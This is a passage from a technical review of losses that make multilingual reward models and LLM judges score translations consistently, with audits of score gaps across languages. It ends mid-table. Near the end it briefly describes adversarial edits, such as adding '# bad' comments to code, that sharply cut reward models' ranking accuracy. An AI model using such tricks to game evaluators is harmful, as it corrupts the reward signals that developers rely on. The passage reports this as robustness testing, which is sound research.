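$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} + \sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Adding the divergence in both directions makes the penalty the same whichever language comes first.

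This penalty comes from earlier work on text classifiers. In *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned XLM-R, a language model pretrained on many languages, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They added a symmetric KL term between the predictions for a text and for an altered version of it, such as a machine translation, a version with some words swapped for foreign ones, or the same text with random noise. With translated training data available, the term raised the smaller XLM-R model's average accuracy on the sentence task from 78.8% to 80.5%. This shows that the term can help a classifier, but because they measured accuracy, it doesn't show how much more often the classifier's predictions agreed.

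Zheng and colleagues used a technique called stop-gradient that carries over to judges. In each of the two sums, they treated the first distribution as a constant when computing gradients. This leaves the value of the loss unchanged, but trains each language's prediction toward the other's as if the other were a fixed label. Predictions in both languages still change, because each serves as the label for the other. Removing stop-gradient lowered results on six of their seven tasks, by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

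For a judge that chooses between two replies, the penalty has a simple form. If the judge picks the first reply with probability $p$ in English and $q$ in Hindi, then

$$L_{\text{KL}} = (p - q)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right).$$

A Bradley–Terry reward model can be treated as such a judge, with $p = \sigma(m^{\text{en}})$ and $q = \sigma(m^{\text{hi}})$. The bracket is then the difference in margins. In the example, margins of 1.5 and 0.5 correspond to probabilities of 0.82 and 0.62, and the penalty is 0.20. Since the penalty depends only on margins, it does not constrain the offset. It is also very small for differences between confident verdicts. Margins of 6 and 5 also differ by 1.0, but the penalty is only 0.004 because both probabilities are above 99%.

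If the judge grades on a scale from 1 to 5, the penalty treats the grades as unrelated labels. Suppose the English judge gives a reply a 5 with 90% probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other grades. A Hindi judge that puts its 90% on 4 incurs the same penalty as one that puts it on 1. A squared difference between the average grades would distinguish the two cases.

No one seems to have trained a multilingual judge with this loss. The recent successors to the 2021 method apply divergences to language models' answers. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency by how much a model's distribution over responses changes when it is translated into another language and back.

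### Matching the hidden states

The internal state that a reward model turns into a score, also called its hidden state, is a vector $h$ of typically several thousand numbers. In the usual design this last step is linear, $r = w \cdot h + c$, where $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $c$ a constant. For the English version $a$ and the Hindi version $b$ of one response,

$$|r(a) - r(b)| = |w \cdot (h(a) - h(b))| \le \lVert w\rVert \cdot \lVert h(a) - h(b)\rVert.$$

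By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap between the two scores is at most $\lVert w\rVert$ times the distance between the two hidden states. Identical states therefore get equal scores, but states that are only close can still get very different scores when $\lVert w\rVert$ is large. With $\lVert w\rVert = 10$, two states 0.2 apart can differ by up to 2 points in score. Different states can also get the same score if they differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. Matching the full states is therefore stricter than penalizing the score gap, and it may erase information about the language that the model uses for other purposes.

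The standard way to match items is a contrastive objective called InfoNCE:

$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\log\frac{e^{s(h_a, h_b)/\tau}}{e^{s(h_a, h_b)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(h_a, h_k)/\tau}}.$$

Here $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the states of the English and Hindi versions of one response, and the $h_k$ are the states of other responses, called negatives. The function $s$ measures similarity, often as a dot product or cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The loss is low when the English version is much more similar to the Hindi version than to any negative.

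The choice of negatives determines what the states have to encode. By default, the negatives are the other responses in the same training batch, which mostly answer other questions. The model can then match the English reply about dough with its Hindi version by topic alone. The good and bad replies share that topic, so their states can end up almost identical, and the inequality above then implies a small margin between them.

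The negatives should therefore include flawed versions of the same reply. One could say that resting makes no difference, and another that the dough needs a minute instead of an hour. To match the correct reply with its translation, the model then has to represent the fact that separates it from the flawed ones. The flawed versions should exist in both languages, because if the preference data are only in English, the preference loss doesn't directly train the model to separate good Hindi replies from bad ones.

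Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used the same kind of counterweight for English reward models, but with preference labels instead of a contrastive loss. They had a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also put pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labeled each pair a tie, since neither answer addressed it. The ties train the model to ignore irrelevant features, while the rewritten answers keep it sensitive to real faults. Together they raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

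A contrastive loss may leave the offset in place even with good negatives. Suppose every Hindi state contains the same extra vector $v$, which adds $w \cdot v$ to every Hindi score. If $s$ is the dot product and all the candidates for an English response are in Hindi, $v$ also adds $h_a \cdot v$ to every similarity. The resulting common factor cancels from the fraction, just as the offset cancels from the Bradley–Terry loss. Adding English negatives prevents this cancellation. Cosine similarity can also leave scores different because it ignores length. If two states point in the same direction and one is 20% longer, their cosine is still 1, but with $c = 0$ the longer one's score is 20% larger in absolute value.

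Nobody seems to have tested whether training with InfoNCE on parallel responses closes a reward model's score gap between languages. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-lingual contrastive learning for nearly the opposite purpose, to collect similarity to English in a separate branch that the judge does not use when grading.

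A different way of matching hidden states does have a test on reward models. DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, needs no parallel responses. It trains a small second network, the critic, to give English states high values and, for example, Korean states low ones, while penalizing it for changing too steeply from one state to the next. The largest difference in average values that such a critic can reach is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the English states to turn them into the Korean ones:

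$$W_1 = \sup_{\lVert f\rVert_L \le 1} \mathbb{E}_{\text{en}}[f(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ko}}[f(h)].$$

The condition $\lVert f\rVert_L \le 1$ limits how steeply $f$ can change. The reward model then adjusts its states to reduce this distance while learning from English preferences.

Because the score is a linear function of the state, the average English and Korean scores can differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert\, W_1$. DIAL therefore limits the offset if the two sets of responses have the same mix of content. It does not limit the gap for any particular response, since good Korean replies could have states close to those of bad English ones. The paper acknowledges a similar risk, that the model may align the two sets through a shortcut without transferring the right idea of quality. It reports better accuracy in Korean, Thai and Chinese, but does not measure score gaps.

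The options differ in what they leave free and in how closely anyone has tested them for this purpose:

| Second term | Value in the example | What can still differ | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared score difference | 5.62 | Nothing in the scores | English reward model, with paraphrases |
| Tie loss | 1.23 above its minimum | Nothing in the scores | Multilingual document scorer, with translations |
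| Squared margin difference | 1.0 | A shift shared by both replies | Language models' own probabilities |
| Symmetric KL | 0.20 | The same shift, and most differences between confident verdicts | Text classifiers |
| InfoNCE on hidden states | Depends on the states | Possibly the offset, depending on negatives and similarity | None on reward-model score gaps |
| Wasserstein distance between languages | Depends on the states | Gaps on individual responses | Reward model in four languages, tested for accuracy |

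For reward models that score multilingual chat responses, the first five are so far constructions from related work.

### English as the target, or an average

Each of these penalties also needs a target. With a frozen English target, the developer computes the English scores once with a fixed copy of the model, then trains the model to match them in the other languages. The better Hindi dough reply would then move from 3.1 toward the English score of 2.0. With a symmetric penalty, both scores move, and if nothing else affects them, they meet at 2.55.

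One reason to use English as the anchor language is that most human preference labels are in English, so the English scores are probably the most accurate. But any errors in those scores spread to every other language. Even when the target is frozen, the English behavior of the model in training can still change, because the languages share weights. Zhao and colleagues included their second term for this reason.

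With more than two languages, penalizing every pair amounts to pulling each score toward the average. For scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of one response in $n$ languages with mean $\bar r$,

$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)^2 = n\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

English then has a weight of only $1/n$ in the target. Averaging reduces the errors if they are independent across languages, but it makes the English scores worse if the model understands several of the languages badly.

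Combining a judge's verdicts across languages can make it less accurate. Fu and Lu prompted a small Qwen model to judge answers in several languages and took the majority verdict. On a test of cause and effect, the vote was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the judge without voting. Half of the answers were correct, so 49% is no better than guessing. On a story-completion test, the vote did slightly better than the judge alone, at 75.3% to 74.5%. Voting does not train the model, but a symmetric penalty would pull it toward a similar consensus during training.

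*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to reward language models during training. One rewards an answer in any language according to how probable the answer is when the model works in English. The other uses the distribution of answers pooled over all languages. The English version makes the other languages more consistent with one another only indirectly. If an answer's Hindi and Korean scores are each within 0.3 points of its English score, they can still be up to 0.6 points apart.

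### Collapse

A model that gives every response the same score is useless, but it has no score gap, no difference in margins and no KL penalty. It therefore minimizes a symmetric consistency penalty on its own, so the first term of the loss has to prevent this solution. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a constant score gives a loss of 0.69 per comparison, which is small relative to the weighted consistency penalty it avoids if $\lambda$ is large.

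Partial collapse is more likely and harder to notice. Suppose that training could only multiply all four dough scores by a common factor $k$. The preference loss for the English and Hindi comparisons plus the score penalty would be

$$\log(1 + e^{-1.5k}) + \log(1 + e^{-0.5k}) + 5.62\,\lambda k^2.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this loss is lowest at $k \approx 0.08$. The average score gap would fall from 1.6 to 0.13, but the English margin would also fall, from 1.5 to 0.13. A real model can also shift the Hindi scores, which removes most of the penalty. Even after a shift of 1.6 points, the best $k$ is only about 0.63.

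Ranking accuracy would not reveal this shrinkage, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. A fair test should divide the score gap between languages by the spread of scores within a language. Chen and colleagues report that the squared difference between languages fell, which could partly reflect shrinkage. They also report that the slope relating one language's scores to another's moved closer to 1, which shrinkage alone would not cause.

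A frozen target penalizes complete collapse. If the English scores stay at 2.0 and 0.5, the best constant score for both Hindi replies is 1.25, which still gives a penalty of 1.125. A contrastive loss also rules out complete collapse, since it cannot be low when all states are the same. Liu, Qi and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the trained model near a fixed reference model. This raises the loss if the model becomes consistent by giving the same bland answer everywhere.

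Representations can collapse even when scores do not. Hong and colleagues argue that reward models should preserve the base model's differences between languages, but a hidden-state penalty reduces them.

For judges, accuracy is the simplest check. Fu and Lu made a judge more consistent without training by showing it its own conflicting verdicts and explanations from several languages and asking again. On a test of ambiguous pronouns, agreement (measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance) rose from 0.22 to 0.39. Accuracy also rose, from 67.0% to 72.9%, so the judge had not just settled on one verdict for everything. Accuracy reached only 68.8% when the judge reconsidered in one language, which suggests that the disagreements between languages were useful, and a consistency penalty that succeeded completely would remove them.

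### What the extra term costs

The second term requires parallel data and more computation. Chen and colleagues spent \$18,720 to translate 600,000 document pairs with GPT-4o, about twice the \$9,740 they spent to have GPT-4o compare the English originals. A cheaper translator might have done nearly as well. They trained another scorer on translations from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.98 with those of the scorer trained on GPT-4o's translations. Zhao and colleagues used only 100 English preference pairs and their translations into six languages.

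During training, the score penalty needs a score for each language version of a response. A margin penalty needs four scores for each pair of languages, two of which the developer may already have computed for the preference loss. With a frozen English target, the developer can compute the English scores once and store them. Penalizing all pairs of 18 languages takes only 153 subtractions once the 18 scores exist. Sampling one or two languages per training step would reduce the computation further.

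Judges that write feedback before their verdict take much more compute to train this way. The probability of a verdict is then an average over all the feedback the judge might write, so the developer has to sample feedback many times in each language to estimate it. Liu, Qi and colleagues faced the same problem with language models' responses. Their full objective requires sampling new responses from the model throughout training, which takes a lot of compute, so they derived a substitute that can use responses collected beforehand.

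Contrastive training needs flawed versions of each response as well as translations, and someone has to check that the flaws survive translation. DIAL needs neither, but it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable, according to its paper. Fu and Lu's method needs no training but adds computation every time the judge is used, with up to three rounds in four languages. It stops early if agreement exceeds 0.8, which with four binary verdicts happens only when all four match.

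### Real differences shrink along with bias

So far, the examples have assumed that parallel responses deserve the same score. Suppose instead that a response has labels $s_1$ in Hindi and $s_2$ in English, which differ by $\delta = s_1 - s_2$. The model fits both labels with squared error and also pays the score penalty:

$$(r_1 - s_1)^2 + (r_2 - s_2)^2 + \lambda(r_1 - r_2)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $r_1$ and $r_2$ to zero gives

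$$r_1 - s_1 + \lambda(r_1 - r_2) = 0, \qquad r_2 - s_2 - \lambda(r_1 - r_2) = 0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $(1 + 2\lambda)(r_1 - r_2) = \delta$, so the gap that remains is

$$r_1 - r_2 = \frac{\delta}{1 + 2\lambda}.$$

Half of the difference between the two scores remains with $\lambda = 0.5$, a third with $\lambda = 1$, and less than 5% with $\lambda = 10$. The average of the two scores does not change.

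The penalty shrinks the gap between the two scores by the same fraction regardless of why the labels differ. Suppose that a Hindi reply to an elderly stranger uses तू, the intimate form of "you", and deserves 1.5 points less than the English reply for its rudeness. With $\lambda = 1$, the model would deduct only 0.5 points, so the penalty would remove two thirds of a real difference in quality. If the Hindi reply is polite but the Hindi annotators are stricter by 1.5 points, the gap would also shrink to 0.5, and the penalty would remove two thirds of the annotators' bias.

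Other penalties change the factor without solving the problem. With English frozen at its label, the remaining gap is $\delta/(1 + \lambda)$. A margin penalty leaves a shared shift alone, but it divides any difference between the Hindi and English margins by $1 + 4\lambda$. The tie loss has the same effect on probabilities. If people shown both versions of a reply prefer the Hindi one with probability $p$, and each such comparison comes with one tie penalty, the model learns a preference of

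$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - \frac{1}{2}}{1 + 2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a real preference of 80% becomes 65%.

These formulas assume that each language has its own labels. In practice, the translated response usually has no label or a copy of the English one. The training data then contain no evidence that the Hindi reply is rude, and for any $\lambda$ above zero, the total loss is lowest when the Hindi and English scores are equal. A smaller $\lambda$ preserves the difference in scores only if the Hindi reply has a Hindi label to counteract the penalty.

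## Audits that score the same responses in many languages

Several groups have run existing evaluators on the same responses in many languages to measure how large score gaps are in practice and how much of them is a constant offset.

### Higher scores in languages with less text

Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed audit of scores. They took 400 prompts and responses from RewardBench, along with their M-RewardBench translations into 22 other languages, and scored every version with four reward models and four prompted judges. The judges graded each response from 1 to 5 and received their instructions in the same language as the response. The reward models received only the prompt and the response.

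The four judges gave the same responses an average score of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian, a range of about half a point. The reward models use different scales, so Zhou and colleagues normalized their scores before averaging them. The normalized average was highest in Greek, at +0.54, and lowest in English, at −0.54.

Languages with less text online tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was −0.81. A value of −1 would mean that a language with more web pages always scored lower than one with fewer. The correlation was weaker for the judges.

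None of these languages is truly short of data. Zhou and colleagues class Hindi, Arabic and Persian as high-resource, although all three are among the languages with the highest scores. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) added Kazakh to the same set because they considered none of the others low-resource. The pattern may not extend to languages with little data, such as Yoruba.

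The evaluators also differ less in which languages they score highest and lowest than in how much their scores shift between languages. Across languages, the average scores of two reward models built on the same Llama model had a correlation of 0.59, and some pairs of evaluators had correlations near zero. A developer therefore has to measure each evaluator's shifts separately.

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the audit with two more recent judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and found ranges of 0.55 to 1.28 points. Both models are far behind the best models of late 2026, and no audit of this kind seems to cover current models.

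### Acceptance rates under one threshold

To see how these shifts affect a filter, Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for all languages at the median score. They then computed each language's acceptance rate, the share of its responses that score above the threshold. The acceptance-rate gap is the highest rate minus the lowest.

Averaged over the four reward models, the gap was 20 points for reasoning, 34 for chat, 37 for safety and 43 for deliberately difficult chat items. Skywork-LLaMA, one of the four, accepted 23% of the rejected safety responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. It still ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly, because a language's score offset cancels when both responses are in that language.

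Language explains only 0.7% to 16.5% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the reward model and the category. Most of the variation comes from the responses themselves. The acceptance rates differ so much because many responses score close to the median, where a modest shift can move them across the threshold.

### Generous scores or missed faults

All these scores are for the rejected response in each pair. Zhou and colleagues chose rejected responses because their scores vary more, but this choice affects what the results mean.

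Suppose a reward model is worse at Hindi than at English, so it separates good replies from bad ones less sharply in Hindi. It might score the good reply about bread dough 2.0 in English and 1.6 in Hindi, and the bad reply 0.5 in English and 0.9 in Hindi. The average is 1.25 in both languages, so Hindi has no overall advantage. But an audit of only bad replies would find the Hindi scores 0.4 points higher than the English ones, and an audit of only good replies would find them 0.4 points lower.

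At least two of the four reward models show signs of this. Gureja and colleagues tested both on all of M-RewardBench. The Llama-based URM ranked responses least accurately in Hebrew, Hindi and Greek, and the Qwen-based BTRM in Greek, Hindi and Persian. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, each model gave the rejected safety responses its highest scores in the same three languages where it ranked least accurately. An offset cannot lower ranking accuracy, so part of the excess probably comes from the models missing what is wrong with a response. Zhou and colleagues do not report average scores for the better responses, which would show how much.

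A developer can subtract a constant score offset between languages, but a reward model that misses faults in Hindi needs training to recognize them.

### Uncertainty as an explanation

Zhou and colleagues suspected that evaluators are more lenient when they are less certain. To test this, they added a term to the split of scores introduced earlier:

$$r_{i,\ell} = f_i + \beta\,\text{NLL}_{i,\ell} + b_\ell + e_{i,\ell}, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\sum_{j} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, c).$$

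The negative log-likelihood (NLL) adds up how improbable each response token $t_j$ is under the reward model's base model, given the instruction $c$ and the tokens before it. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount that each unit of NLL adds to the score. Because the content is the same in every language, Zhou and colleagues take a higher NLL to mean that the language is harder for the model.

Languages with a higher average NLL got higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.67 for the four reward models. But uncertainty did not explain the whole effect. Adding the language to a regression that already included NLL significantly improved the fit in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category.

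If uncertainty itself raised scores, more surprising responses should also score higher within a single language. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 368 regressions, one for each combination of language, reward model and category. The relation was significantly positive in 143, significantly negative in 66 and not significant in the other 159.

The measure of uncertainty is also questionable. For URM, the average NLL was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token was almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. The Hebrew texts must therefore have had about 2.6 times as many tokens, and NLL was in effect a measure of length in tokens. Zhou and colleagues chose the sum because tokenizers split less familiar languages into more pieces, and dividing by the number of pieces would hide that difficulty. But this means their data can't be used to tell whether a reward model is lenient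 when uncertain or favors longer inputs. The values per token are also implausibly high. Guessing at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give 11.8, so a value near 34 suggests an error in the calculation.

Other measures give the idea some independent support. For two of the judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five judgments of each response and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. Responses got higher grades in languages where the judgments differed more, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. Uncertainty may well be part of the explanation, but nobody has changed an evaluator's uncertainty and measured the effect on its scores.

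### Subtracting the offset

The cheapest alternative to consistency training is to estimate each language's offset and subtract it. Zhou and colleagues used the average score in the language minus the average over all languages:

$$\hat b_\ell = \bar r_\ell - \bar r, \qquad r'_{i,\ell} = r_{i,\ell} - \hat b_\ell.$$

With a fixed cut-off, this is the same as giving each language its own threshold. It reduced the acceptance-rate gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average:

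| Category | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Difficult chat | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |

Zhou and colleagues also report that the correction removed 100% of the variance between the languages' average scores, but subtracting the averages makes them equal by construction. They appear to have estimated the offsets on the same responses they used to test the correction, so it may work less well on new ones. Per-language thresholds also fail when the system misidentifies the language, as can happen with text that mixes languages.

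Part of the remaining difference arises because the corrected scores are more spread out in English (standard deviation 5.92) than in Hindi (4.70). This matters little for a threshold near the middle of the scores but more for a strict one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 10 points above the average would accept 4.6% of English responses and only 1.7% of Hindi ones. Rescaling the scores in each language would fix this too.

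No correction of this kind can remove the language-by-item interaction, the part of a score that depends on the particular combination of response and language. To measure it, Zhou and colleagues averaged each response's corrected scores over all 23 languages. These averages explained 81.2% of the variance in the corrected scores, and the interaction accounted for the other 18.8%. The interaction's share ranged from 10.8% for BTRM to 25.3% for the Gemma-based Skywork model.

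Consistency training could help with this interaction in a way that subtraction cannot, though the interaction may have only a modest effect on acceptance rates. Each category had only 100 responses per language. If the interaction is independent across languages and the scores follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages. Most of the remaining 11.6 points could therefore come from the small sample rather than from a lasting advantage for any language.

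### Agreement between verdicts

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports the best-known figure for judges, a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. Fu and Liu tested five judges on parallel data for question answering, mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue, covering 25 languages in total. The judges received instructions in English and rated each dataset's reference answers, either as correct or incorrect or on a scale from 1 to 5.

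Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters. Fu and Liu treated the judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P$ is the share of language pairs with matching verdicts, averaged over the answers. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the verdicts were assigned at random in the same overall proportions.

The abstract gives the average kappa as approximately 0.3, but the 50 values in the main results average 0.21. They average 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o had the highest value, 0.54, on summaries. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

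Kappa can be low even when nearly all the verdicts match. In question answering, GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the reference answers and had a kappa of 0.14. At that approval rate, chance agreement is $0.977^2 + 0.023^2$, or about 95.5%, so a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to matching verdicts in about 96% of cases. On summaries, GPT-4o approved 65.6% of the answers. Its kappa was much higher, at 0.54, but that corresponds to matching verdicts in only about 79% of cases.

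*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports the same problem. Kappa fell toward zero on reference answers, where most grades are near the top of the scale, even though raw agreement was substantial. A kappa of 0.3 on such data is therefore weak evidence of serious inconsistency.

Fu and Liu also tried a majority vote of three open judges. The vote usually had a higher kappa than the least consistent of the three, but it beat the most consistent one in only two of ten comparisons.

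Consistency and accuracy can also diverge when judges compare two responses. Gureja and colleagues measured how well each judge's choices in other languages matched its choices in English. Gemma 2 9B ranked responses more accurately than Llama 3 70B on average (76.6% against 71.8%), yet its choices matched its own English choices less often. Most mismatches were in open-ended chat, with fewer in reasoning and safety items, which more often have a clear right answer.

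### Flipped preferences in English and Chinese

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, looked more closely at one pair of languages, English and Chinese. The test used all 419 items of LLMBar, a benchmark in which one of two responses objectively follows the instructions better. GPT-4.1 mini produced a Chinese version and a mixed Chinese-English version of each item. Four judges then compared each pair of responses in both orders.

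The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge's choice differs from its choice on the English version. It ranged from 10.7% to 14.4% across the four judges and two altered versions. Every judge was most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, was right in 77.9% of the English comparisons and 71.7% of the Chinese ones. These figures and the share of its verdicts that changed between right and wrong imply that about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and about 4% went from wrong to right.

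Much of this may be general instability. When Yin swapped the order of the two responses in English, 9.3% to 15.0% of the choices changed, almost as many as when the items were in Chinese and the order stayed the same (11.1% to 14.4%). The judges' choices on many LLMBar items are evidently so unstable that any change in presentation can reverse them. Rewording the English items would have been a useful control.

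In a second test, Yin checked directly whether the judges favor English by pairing the English version of the better response with its Chinese translation. The right verdict was a tie, which the judges gave in 82.3% to 97.5% of cases. When they chose a winner, all four picked Chinese more often than English.

Translation errors could have caused some of the flips, especially if the translator accidentally fixed a flaw in the worse response. Yin told the translator to preserve every error and ran automatic checks on the translations. With the 19 flagged items excluded, the flip rates were still 9.1% to 13.8%. But the checks caught only mechanical problems, such as missing text or changed numbers, and no bilingual reader systematically compared the versions.

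### The language of the instructions

Mehrabi and colleagues (October 2026) found that how they prompted the judge could change which languages got higher grades. They combined nine ways of prompting with four open judges and collected more than a million grades in 27 languages, 18 of which they class as low-resource. Most of the graded texts were human-written references.

In one comparison, they translated the instructions and grading rubric from English into the language of the text. This raised Gemma 3 27B's average grade by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32. The two Qwen judges' averages fell by 0.20 and 0.10. Aya's average for Yoruba fell by 2.16 points, more than half the scale.

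Gemma's increase is partly due to its unusually low baseline. With the plain English prompt, its average grade for question answering was 2.29, far below the other judges' averages, and its grades under the other prompts were closer to theirs. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so a bad translation of the rubric may explain part of Aya's fall.

The translated rubric changed how well the grades matched human ratings, as well as how high they were. On machine translations into African languages, it gave Gemma its highest correlation with the human ratings (0.46) and Aya its lowest (0.22). To know whether a translated rubric helps, a developer has to test it on the judge they plan to use.

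Changing the prompt also reversed the gap between English and low-resource languages. The average English grade was 0.13 points lower than the average for low-resource languages when English instructions told the judge not to penalize other languages, and 0.21 points higher when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Mathematics contributed heavily to both figures, with gaps of −0.79 and +0.54, but the study included only eight mathematics problems per language. Several of the datasets also exist in only one language, so unlike the audit by Zhou and colleagues, this comparison partly reflects differences in content.

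### Why the audits favor different languages

Laskar and colleagues come closest to contradicting Zhou and colleagues. They tested 22 vision-language models as judges in 25 languages and counted how often each picked the better of two answers to questions about images. English was often the best language and Kazakh usually the worst. The strongest judge, GPT-5, was almost equally accurate across languages, scoring between 80.6% and 82.5%, while the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was right 69.6% of the time in English and 62.0% in Kazakh.

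| Audit | What the evaluator returned | What it assessed | Languages that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A score for one response | Rejected responses | Higher scores in languages with less web text |
| *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* | A verdict or grade for one answer | Reference answers | Closer agreement with English in European languages |
| Yin | A choice between two responses | Better and worse responses | Higher accuracy in English |
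| Mehrabi and colleagues | A grade for one text | Mostly human-written references | Depends on the judge, the prompt and the task |
| Laskar and colleagues | A choice between two answers | Better and worse answers about images | Often higher accuracy in English, usually lowest in Kazakh |

These results are compatible because one evaluator can be more accurate in English and more generous in Hindi. Yin and Laskar and colleagues had judges choose between two responses in the same language. The offset doesn't affect that choice, so their audits measured how well judges tell good responses from bad ones. Judges tend to do this best in English, the language of most of their training data. Pointwise scores include the offset, so audits that use them also measure how generous a judge is in each language.

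The choice of responses can change which languages get higher pointwise scores. If an evaluator is worse at telling good responses from bad in a language, it scores bad responses too high and good ones too low. Zhou and colleagues scored rejected responses and found higher scores in languages with less text. Mehrabi and colleagues graded mostly reference answers, which the same weakness would push too low, and found gaps in both directions. An audit that scored both good and bad responses with the same evaluators would show how much the choice of responses matters.

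A prompted judge's scores can also depend on the language of the rubric. Zhou and colleagues translated the rubric into every language, so their half-point range combines its effect with that of the response. The reward models had no rubric and their scores still differed between languages, so the rubric cannot be the whole explanation.

### Bias, translation faults and real differences

An audit on parallel responses observes only the total gap. If $q_{i,\ell}$ is the quality that response $i$ really has in language $\ell$, and $d_{i,\ell}$ the evaluator's error, then

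$$r_{i,\text{hi}} - r_{i,\text{en}} = (q_{i,\text{hi}} - q_{i,\text{en}}) + (d_{i,\text{hi}} - d_{i,\text{en}}).$$

The second bracket is bias. The first is zero only if the two versions are equally good. They can differ in quality because the translator damaged or repaired the response, or because the same content suits speakers of one language better. The scores alone do not show how much of the total comes from each bracket.

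Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench, the main audit, by translating items with Google Translate and then removing those with several errors or with concepts specific to English. They state that they did not test human-written translations. Zhou and colleagues, however, describe the benchmark as professionally translated by humans.

Native speakers checked samples in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. After the filtering and corrections, they agreed with the original English preference in 94% to 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the better response usually remained better. It does not show that each response was as good as its English original, which a comparison of scores assumes.

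Machine translation might also explain why the reward models scored English lowest, since only the English responses were untranslated and some judges rate machine-translated text more highly. This bias would not explain the large differences among the 22 translated languages unless the translations vary greatly in quality.

Poor translation can create differences between languages where there were none. Laskar and colleagues translated part of their benchmark with three versions of Gemini and tested the same judges on each translation. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 68.8% with the best translator to 58.1% with the worst. For the smallest Qwen judge, the variance in accuracy between languages rose from 1.6 to 13.2. The judges' ranking did not change, so a bad translation may matter less for choosing a judge than for estimating how fairly it treats each language.

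The quality of a response can also differ between languages. Gureja and colleagues found items for which native speakers preferred the response that was worse in English. An evaluator would be right to change its verdict on those items, but an audit would count the change as an inconsistency.

To separate these causes, researchers would need people who read both languages to rate the original and the translation on the same scale. If the raters find the two versions equally good, any gap in the evaluator's scores is the evaluator's error. Such checks are uncommon. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of multilingual judging, searched the titles and abstracts of a large archive of language-processing papers. Of 650 papers on judges, only 33 used them to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 compared the judge with human or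 reference labels in at least one language, but that does not validate the judge in the other languages. Only one of the 33 combined the verdicts of several judges.

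## Training experiments on reward models and judges

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a reward model or judge for chat responses that was trained with an explicit penalty on differences between languages and then tested for a smaller score gap. Companies may have tried this without publishing the results. The closest published work is the document scorer that Chen and colleagues trained with the tie loss, but it does not grade answers to prompts. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on translationese bias that most multilingual judges are trained with standard supervised fine-tuning.

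### A penalty on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues, from Meta and MIT, ran the controlled test closest to this problem. Their benchmark, reWordBench, applies 28 kinds of change to the English items of RewardBench, none of which should change which of two responses is better. Some are mild, such as typos, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back, while others are adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program. Leading reward models were fragile under these changes. In one case, swapping the format of the final answers in mathematics problems cut ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

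They then trained three reward models from the same Llama 3 starting point on HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored responses from open-ended conversations. The standard model was trained only to match the labels. The second was also trained on machine-written paraphrases, which kept the labels of the original responses. The third was trained with the squared penalty on score differences between a response and its paraphrase, with a weight of 10.

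The table compares the standard model (left of each arrow) with the penalized one (right):

| Category | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on altered items | Drop, all changes | Drop, paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
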